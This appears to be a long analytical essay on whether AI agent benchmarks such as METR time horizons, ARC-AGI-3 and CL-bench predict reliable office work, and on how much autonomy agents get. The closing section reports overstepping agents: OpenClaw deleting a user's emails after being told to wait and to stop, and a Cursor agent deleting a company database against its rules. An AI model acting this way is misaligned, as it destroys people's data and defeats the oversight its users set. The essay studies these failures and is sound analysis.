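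A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, with an average of 16.6 criteria per task. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average across the models was 17.2%. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1%, so memorised knowledge contributed almost nothing.

The strict scoring hides how close many answers came. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, and if it had met those too, it would have solved about 37%. Even an ideal model might not reach 100%, because the scoring program can make mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to an average task, with 16.6 criteria, would fail about 15% of the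 time (1 − 0.99^16.6).

A near miss can still be serious. An agent that merges every duplicate correctly but overlooks the rule on unpaid invoices would meet most of the manager's criteria. Zhong and colleagues found that in three quarters of the tasks a model failed on one criterion, it had missed a local rule about what an answer must include or how to produce it, such as a required warning or the order of the steps. The documents contained nearly all of these rules. But only 23% of the rules could be inferred from the user's request, so a model that searched for passages related to the request would miss most of them.

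When the researchers told the model to look for such rules, its lists covered 94% of those that the scoring later checked. The model had this ability but did not use it by default, like the older chat models that flagged ambiguity only when someone asked about it.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The model lists the rules it finds in the documents, writes a draft that follows them, then checks the draft against each rule and repairs any violations. With this procedure, GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, rose from 14.1% to 19.4%. The gain evidently came from the list. When the researchers gave the model a list from a different task, it did worse than with no list, and when they had it criticise its draft in general terms using the same amount of computation, the gain disappeared.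 *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a different method, which extracts reusable skills from the documents and raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%.

But a gain of about five points is small for a model that can list 94% of the rules. Most of the remaining failures must come from applying rules or learning the content itself. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had ignored something in the documents in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%; some failures involved both. The better models ignored less, but all the models misapplied what they had read at about the same rate. The models also did much better on legal tasks that called for finding and applying an explicit provision, of which GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, than on those that called for advice on a complicated case. This fits the view that judgement will lag behind work with explicit rules.

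It is hard to tell how far models have come since. In December 2026, AnotherWrapper's comparison page *Cl Bench* ranked Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8%. But the page covered only three models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show what those companies' autumn models can do. Newer models aren't always better at this. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% in the original tests, 5.6 points less than its predecessor, partly because it more often broke constraints that the documents stated explicitly.

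### Working out the aim of an unfamiliar game

In the tests so far, the model gets instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides none. The player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions. Suppose one action moves a red block, the block stops at grey cells, and the level ends when it covers a blue one. The player has to discover these rules by trying actions. According to *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent for such environments, later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so a player who has understood the first levels has an advantage.

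The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who play the game for the first time. For each level that the player completes,

level score = (human actions / player's actions)².

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI agent 100. The agent finishes the level but scores only (10/100)², or 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, an agent that beats the human baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, and later levels count for more. Unlike tests that only count successes, this scoring penalises agents that try everything until something works.

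When the foundation released the games, the best model scored 0.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores reflect both how many actions the models needed and the levels they never finished. If Astra had completed every level with the same efficiency, its score would mean that it needed about 1.26 times as many actions as a person, since 1/1.26² ≈ 0.63. By the same calculation, a score of 0.5% would mean 14 times as many.

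Memorised solutions probably don't explain the rise. Anyone can practise on the 25 public games, but the foundation reserves 55 others for tests it runs itself and another 55 for its competition. Developers could still have trained their models on many similar games, and, as with HiL-Bench, the gains might not carry over to office work.

The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, includes a comparison that imitates the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but replaces the grids with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than it did. The copies could not be exact because some of the original puzzles are about space, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in interpreting the picture. It also suggests that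 models were already fairly good at finding rules by experiment when they could read the situation as text, which is closer to the customer database than coloured cells are.

ARC-AGI-3 also lets agents experiment with little penalty. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent can restart the current level at any time, and this counts as one action. An agent on the live database can't restart after a deletion. An action that risks the company's records would be far more serious than one that counts rows, but the games would count each as one action. So a high score supports the claim that an agent can discover rules and aims efficiently, but not that it can tell which experiments are safe.

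### Whether the model or the system earned the score

On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the context window. The model was the same, so the additional 37 points came from the software around it. In a long game, that software affects which earlier observations are still available when the model chooses its next move. An agent that has lost its notes on what the red block does must use actions to relearn it.

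To divide the improvement since March between the software and the model, we would also need to know how the best model from March would have done with the new harness. Without that result, we can't attribute 37% of the improvement to the software and the rest to the model. A score of 1% would mean that the harness helps only a model that can already play, while a score of 50% would mean that the model contributed much less to the improvement than it seems. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* uses a design that can separate the two effects. It tests four versions of an agent with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, and runs each of the 16 combinations on all 25 public games.

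The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months bears on the dispute with Gary Marcus because these scores came from the standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. If reliability came mainly from rules that programmers add around the model, scores with this neutral harness should have levelled off. The rise also counts against the claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar situations at all, since nobody had told the model what the games were about. It doesn't show that the architecture is reliable enough for high-stakes work, and Marcus could fairly reply that the near-perfect score needed additional software.

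The sales manager buys a whole product, so the score of the whole system may be the better guide for her if she gets the same system. But her agent might run in her company's own software, with different tools and a different way of shortening long histories. In that case the score with the standard harness is more informative, although her company's harness could be worse than the standard one.

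### From the tests to an office

Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* tests models on recordings of people who hesitate, interrupt, correct themselves and talk over background noise. In October 2026 the best score was 60.4%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.4%, compared with 78.7% on the written conversations. The two tests use different conversations and criteria, so the 20-point gap is not an exact measure of the effect of speech. But a company that expects its agent to follow meetings should not rely on the score for typed messages.

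A second version of CL-bench replaces manuals with everyday material. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, its 405 tasks draw on messages between people, scattered notes with later revisions, and records of what someone did. The rule about unpaid invoices would be in material like this, if it was recorded anywhere. The sales manager's office has one data policy and ten years of email, so a model that did well on manuals but badly on everyday material would be of limited help there.

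An agent may also fail to act on something that it can state correctly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what others believe, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to those beliefs. It reviews research that found that strong results on the first do not guarantee the second. In the accountant's case, an agent might answer correctly that she doesn't know about the new names, which would earn full marks on most of the belief tests described here, and then send her a message that uses those names without explanation.

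All four kinds of test also guarantee that the model can find what it needs. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user reveals every piece by the end, the false-belief stories mention who saw what, the CL-bench documents contain every rule, and the games can be solved by playing. In an office, the missing rule may be on page 40 of a document or known only to the accountant. Models in the CL-bench tests occasionally declined a task because they thought the documents lacked some information. They were always wrong, so training on such tasks would teach a model to keep looking. In HiL-Bench the answer is never in the files, so training on it teaches the model to ask. An agent that has learned both habits still has to tell which situation it is in. Researchers could test this by mixing the two kinds of task, with the invoice rule in the documents only half the time, and counting the needless questions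 and the wrongly deleted customer records.

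## Whether long task horizons carry over to real work

Cleaning up the customer database might take a person a week. An agent that has understood the request still has to work correctly until the end. The best-known evidence on whether it can comes from METR's task horizons. In November 2026 the newest models reached a horizon of about a working week. Yet Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates from OpenAI's and Google's figures that their agents are reliable only on research tasks that would take a person 9 to 16 minutes. These findings can both be true because METR's headline figure uses a success rate of 50% while Naam's uses 80%, and because a week of METR's tasks is not equivalent to a week of office work.

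### From human times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

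METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one programmer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which is the same as

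p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/k).

If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the curve can be much flatter than that. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a k of about 0.58. On such a curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, and failures would be rare only on very short tasks.

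METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculations, so the example illustrates the method, not what current models can do. The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

A 50% horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some tasks and be useless for others. A sales manager who doesn't know which kind of task she has can't assume that a second attempt will succeed if the first one fails.

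The horizon also measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as separate one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each do one. If the clean-up consists of 10,000 separate decisions about possible duplicates, it could take a person weeks and still be a short task by METR's definition. It becomes a long task if each merge affects the next step, for instance because invoices and mailing lists refer to the merged records.

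### The November update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower one, and horizons would take more than a year to grow that much even if they doubled every 3.6 months. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

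On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the set includes more open-ended work, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

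The figure of a week is plausible given what METR had seen inside AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects which would take experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security holes, was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate what an adversary would do.

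Longer tasks solve one measurement problem, but finding out how long they take people is expensive. If five professionals each attempt a week-long task, METR has to pay for 200 hours of skilled work to learn the length of that one task. Asking an expert for an estimate is much cheaper, but any error in the estimate causes an error in the measured time horizon.

Models also did poorly on the update's judgement tasks, which included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports second-hand that METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, but how much this shows about the models depends on how many designs the staff saw. If they saw ten, finding none useful would still be compatible with a true success rate of one in four, whereas finding none useful in a hundred would put the rate below about 3%.

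A model with a week-long horizon on software can fail at a much shorter task of another kind, such as scoring an argument, which may take a person well under an hour. No single task length therefore describes what the model can do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same news report, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended ones.

### Extending the trend to 2027 and 2029

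If the horizon is one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, a year of growth multiplies it by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) found in January that horizons had doubled every 196 days since GPT-2. The table starts from a one-week horizon on 20 November 2026 and extends both rates to the ends of the two windows.

| Doubling time | After one year | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
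|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 weeks | 13 weeks | More than 25 years |
| 196 days | Under 4 weeks | About 4 weeks | Just over a year |

At either rate, agents would be able to do tasks that would take a person several weeks by the end of 2027. By the end of 2029 the two projections differ by a factor of more than 20. The faster one reaches 25 years, which is mainly a reason to doubt that the rate can be extended that far. METR could not time anyone on a 25-year task, and a company would give that much work to a team.

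The table also shows 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, it will reach any given length about a year later, so agents would first complete four out of five week-long tasks in late 2027. For 99 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.5's curve implies a delay of about three and a half years, until spring 2030. With a steeper curve, where k is 1, the delay would be only two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend but has not measured this at 99%, so the dates are very rough. They suggest that agents could become dependable at week-long tasks years after they first complete half of them.

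Such extrapolations assume, among other things, that multiplying the horizon by ten is always about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing METR's assumption of a straight line with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

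Most of the progress from GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, to o1, with about 40 minutes, fell within the easy stretch, so that part of the chart probably exaggerates how much the models improved. But the recent growth came on longer tasks, where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, so his finding does not account for it. Nobody yet knows whether the line stays straight for tasks that take between a week and several months.

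METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in those estimates included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, changes of up to 10% would mean the time horizon grows 8-fold to 13-fold in a year.

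The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But under rapid exponential growth, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. If three people give up on a task and one finishes in an hour, METR records an hour, even though the task is evidently hard for people. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

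The trend will also continue only if its causes do, and past growth owes a good deal to training on work that programs can check. Epoch AI found that the three measures on which progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It saw no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and is unlike the tasks developers have recently focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed a change. Still, if the trend depends on which tasks developers choose for training, it may not extend to other work.

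### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work even in AI research, where one would expect agents to do best. He cites the success rates by task length that OpenAI began publishing in September and updated in November, and a similar chart that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that the horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

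He compares these figures with what METR's chart would predict. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's index score gives a rough prediction of its horizon. The predictions were roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. But they came from a rule fitted to other models. The longest 80% horizon in Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

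Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's testers have never seen the task before, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, and such experts are ten times as fast, this difference alone would reduce his gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. If experts are only three times as fast, both gaps would still be more than tenfold.

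METR's tasks are also self-contained and scored by a program, while OpenAI's are work that researchers wanted done, and the agent succeeds if it finishes without their help. OpenAI has to estimate both whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have taken. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. The agents rarely did high-level planning, so people had usually decided what to do before an agent became involved.

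Success rates in the November figures also varied by type of task, as well as length. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical ones and 43% of those that built research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded only 35% of the time when they had to launch training runs, less than half their rate for monitoring such runs. Work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct, which is especially dangerous when the manager can't easily inspect ten thousand records.

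Naam's most important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Without that slower growth, the gap would be a weaker reason for pessimism, because 33-fold is only five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. OpenAI published success rates for tasks of two to four hours (23% in March and 46% in October) and four to eight hours (13% and 35%). Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with task lengths set at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives the following horizons.

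| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the gains were proportionally larger on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. The 80% figure is very uncertain, since it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October rate for the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes, so its growth is more certain than the apparent standstill at 80%.

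Reliability might improve more slowly in real work if some requests fail whatever their length, because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. A developer could double the agent's skill at long jobs without removing any of these failures. If 15% of requests failed this way, then with a k of 1 the 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of h instead of a quarter. If 20% did, even a perfectly skilled agent could not succeed more than 80% of the time, and there would be no 80% horizon.

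Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures of this kind, including those caused by ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors. This makes the comparison with METR fairer, because METR's tasks are designed to be clear. But ambiguous requests are part of the sales manager's job, and a good question would have prevented some of these failures. The lower, unadjusted figure is closer to what she would experience if she typed "clean up the database" and left the agent alone.

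Naam overstates his case when he calls the charts wrong about the future growth of AI. Success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled within seven months, so rapid progress on benchmarks did accompany rapid progress in practice. Google's data cover a single period, so they cannot show growth. OpenAI's cover one company over less than a year, and its researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, given Naam's figures, a one-week horizon does not justify handing over a week of ordinary work.

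METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote. On its page about task horizons, it warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do every eight-hour job. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It argues that the trend is still useful because it found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. On that view, horizons for messy work are shorter but grow at a similar rate, whereas Naam's data suggest that they may grow more slowly at high success rates.

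### What METR's tasks leave out

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Naam and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, unrepresentative group. Much of his case rests on five differences, which METR itself had listed, between its tasks and real ones. They include automatic scoring, the absence of other agents to work with or against, few limits on resources, and few penalties for mistakes.

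The last of these matters most for the database. In a typical programming test, an agent can break something and repair it before submitting the result without lowering its score. On the live copy, a customer may receive the wrong invoice before the agent fixes the mistake. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on how many mistakes they make and then correct. METR could measure this by counting harmful intermediate steps as well as final successes.

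Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the same models also improved at the work OpenAI's researchers gave them. But Lee identifies a problem that better scoring would not solve. At work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. A programmer can be timed on a clear task, but no one can time how long it takes to clean up a database if the manager and the accountant disagree about what counts as clean.

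### Whole projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, avoids some of these problems by using paid freelance projects. Each project consists of a client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The projects are much more varied than METR's tasks and come from fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis.

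Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Projects get no partial credit, so an architectural model with one missing wall would probably fail even if the rest were excellent.

The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared and about 21% in October 2026. The later score means that the best system produced acceptable work for about one project in five, and a client would still have had to check all five to find it. It doesn't measure how much of an average project AI could do, or how many freelancers had lost their jobs.

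Most of the projects take a professional less than a working week. If METR's horizon applied to them, a model that completes half of week-long tasks should complete more than half of these. The much lower score is good evidence that the horizon does not transfer directly to other fields. But the models may fail for reasons unrelated to length, since many projects require a trained eye or software that agents use badly. The score also rose about eightfold in a year, so the index only weakly supports sceptics' doubts about 2027.

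*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to office work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and compared the results with the standard it expects of an employee. None of the models met it, including the two that led Epoch's own capabilities index. Epoch knows its work well enough to notice errors that an outside grader would miss. But one research institute is a small sample, and a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee a great deal of time.

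### Missing instructions in longer jobs

METR writes complete instructions so that its test is fair to both people and agents. The freelance projects also come with a complete brief, and the index excludes work that requires a conversation with the client. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on both tests without ever asking a question, and neither test can show whether it would notice that the sales manager forgot to say which copy of the database she meant.

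This omission matters more as the jobs get longer. Suppose a job contains one important gap for each day of work, and the agent handles each gap correctly 80% of the time, whether by asking, by looking it up or by guessing. That is about the share of blockers that the best HiL-Bench agents seem to find. If the agent makes no other mistakes and never gets a second chance, it completes a one-week job with a probability of

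0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

For a ten-week job with 50 gaps, the probability is about one in 70,000. To complete half of all ten-week jobs, the agent would have to handle 98.6% of the gaps correctly. Better programming would not help in this example. A model whose horizon on METR's tasks grew from one week to ten would still be unlikely to complete one week of the manager's work.

Real jobs are easier than this in some ways, since one answer may fill several gaps and the agent can discover some of its mistakes. They can also be harder, because an early wrong assumption affects all the later work built on it. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by removing information from METR's longer tasks, as HiL-Bench does with shorter ones, and measuring the horizon again with someone available to answer questions. If the horizon fell from a week to a day, the agent's ability to ask questions would be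 limiting its useful working time far more than its technical skill was.

If the manager reviews the work every Friday and can catch and repair that week's mistakes, only about five gaps build up between reviews, however long the whole job takes.

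## Whether more independent agents still stop to ask

A review on Friday can't stop the agent from deleting a record on Monday, so between reviews the sales manager depends on the agent to stop by itself when it lacks a fact or is about to do something she has not authorised. If agents ask more as they take on longer jobs, she can leave them alone for longer at little extra risk. But if the training that makes them persistent also makes them less willing to stop, a more capable agent may need tighter limits than its predecessor. Records of how people used agents in early 2026 somewhat support the first possibility, and accidents that year support the second.

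### How people used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two kinds of records. Whole sessions from Claude Code show how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 separate tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. These calls cover more kinds of work, but the company could not link them into sessions.

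The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which had hardly changed in months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. So the growth was confined to a very small share of the work, probably the most ambitious. Turn length is only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job in less time.

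People let the agent work more independently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

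That is plausible, but the most experienced users were unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. They may also have interrupted the agent more because they gave it harder jobs.

### Why Claude stopped

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and this difference grew with task complexity. The table lists its most common reasons for stopping and what each required from the user.

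| Why Claude stopped | Share | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% | Access, and with it a kind of permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

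Only about one stop in nine was clearly a request for permission. At the time, Claude Code's default settings already made users approve each action, so the model had little reason to ask for approval itself. The low share therefore doesn't show that Claude rarely needed permission.

The rise in questions also doesn't show that Claude asked them at the right moments. Suppose a simple job has one important gap and a complex job has five. An agent that asks one useful question in every two simple jobs and one in every complex job asks twice as often on complex jobs, but covers only 20% of their gaps, compared with 50% on simple jobs. Researchers can measure this with HiL-Bench, which has a list of the gaps, but not with half a million private sessions that lack one. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time, and that features such as planning mode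 may affect how often it asks.

In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or made a correction. Claude might have learned some of this earlier by asking a good question, but not where users noticed the problem only after seeing the result.

Claude also rated how complex each task was and classified why each turn had ended, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking its judgments against the underlying conversations. Claude may rate a session as more complex because it contains many questions, which would explain some of the link between complexity and asking.

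### Newer figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed in June and covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

An expert's instruction may already contain the information the agent would otherwise have to ask for. If so, an agent can work longer between questions without neglecting what the user wants. The evidence is partly circular, however, because Claude rated users' expertise in part by how precisely they gave directions.

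By summer, many users had largely stopped reviewing permissions. When Anthropic announced auto mode in August, it said that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

The company also tested how well people review these prompts. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. At these rates, an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under the automatic check for as many to get through as under human review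 (86.4/11 ≈ 7.9).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager looking at her own customers. Sessions from real use showed a similar pattern. Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automatic check. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims.

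Auto mode replaces most requests for permission, but it can't replace clarifying questions. Its check screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so merging the records of two different customers who share a name may pass as routine maintenance. The switch also makes it harder to extrapolate from the February figures, because new users now start without approving each step, before they have learned to trust the agent.

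### Whether users give models too little latitude

In February Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already handle more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also compared its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

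Anthropic acknowledges that the last two figures are not directly comparable, and comparing them can't establish a gap. METR's figure is the time a task takes a person, so an agent working seven times as fast would finish in about 41 minutes, almost exactly as long as the longest turns. Claude needed less help from staff as it improved, but that doesn't show that users elsewhere were holding it back. The median turn may last only 45 seconds because most requests are small.

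Users don't seem to supervise difficult work more closely, as we would expect them to if they were too cautious. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made for the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those for highly complex ones. Approving every action becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Users may also miss the most serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

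As with questions, how much freedom an agent should have depends on how much time an error would take to fix. Suppose a manager saves five hours by not checking the agent's work, and there is a 5% chance of a mistake that she would have caught. If the mistake would take 200 hours to fix, the expected loss is ten hours, so she should check. If a backup cuts the repair to ten hours, the expected loss with an equally capable model is only half an hour, so she should leave the agent alone.

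Only about 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible actions, but long jobs contain many calls. If such actions were spread evenly across calls, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^100). In practice, they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers.

The user may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Wells Fargo and Citi hold customers responsible for errors by any agent they allow to use their accounts. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* argues that accountability stays with the company that chose the agent and decided what authority to give it. Others want developers to pay. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports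 that a dozen states, including California, are suing OpenAI over an alleged lack of safety measures. Until courts or contracts settle who is liable, the manager's employer has good reason to give the agent less freedom than its success rate alone would justify.

Anthropic's claim is therefore most convincing for programming, where tests catch many errors and earlier versions are easy to restore, and much less convincing for work on a live customer database.

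### Agents that exceeded their authority

In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. OpenClaw apparently dropped that instruction when it condensed the contents of her real inbox to fit the context window.

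The agent acted without permission. Yue had already given it the relevant information, so it only needed to wait for her approval. A question about which emails mattered would have been welcome, but it would not have authorized the agent to delete any. The Blaze mentions a similar case, where a Cursor agent deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions.

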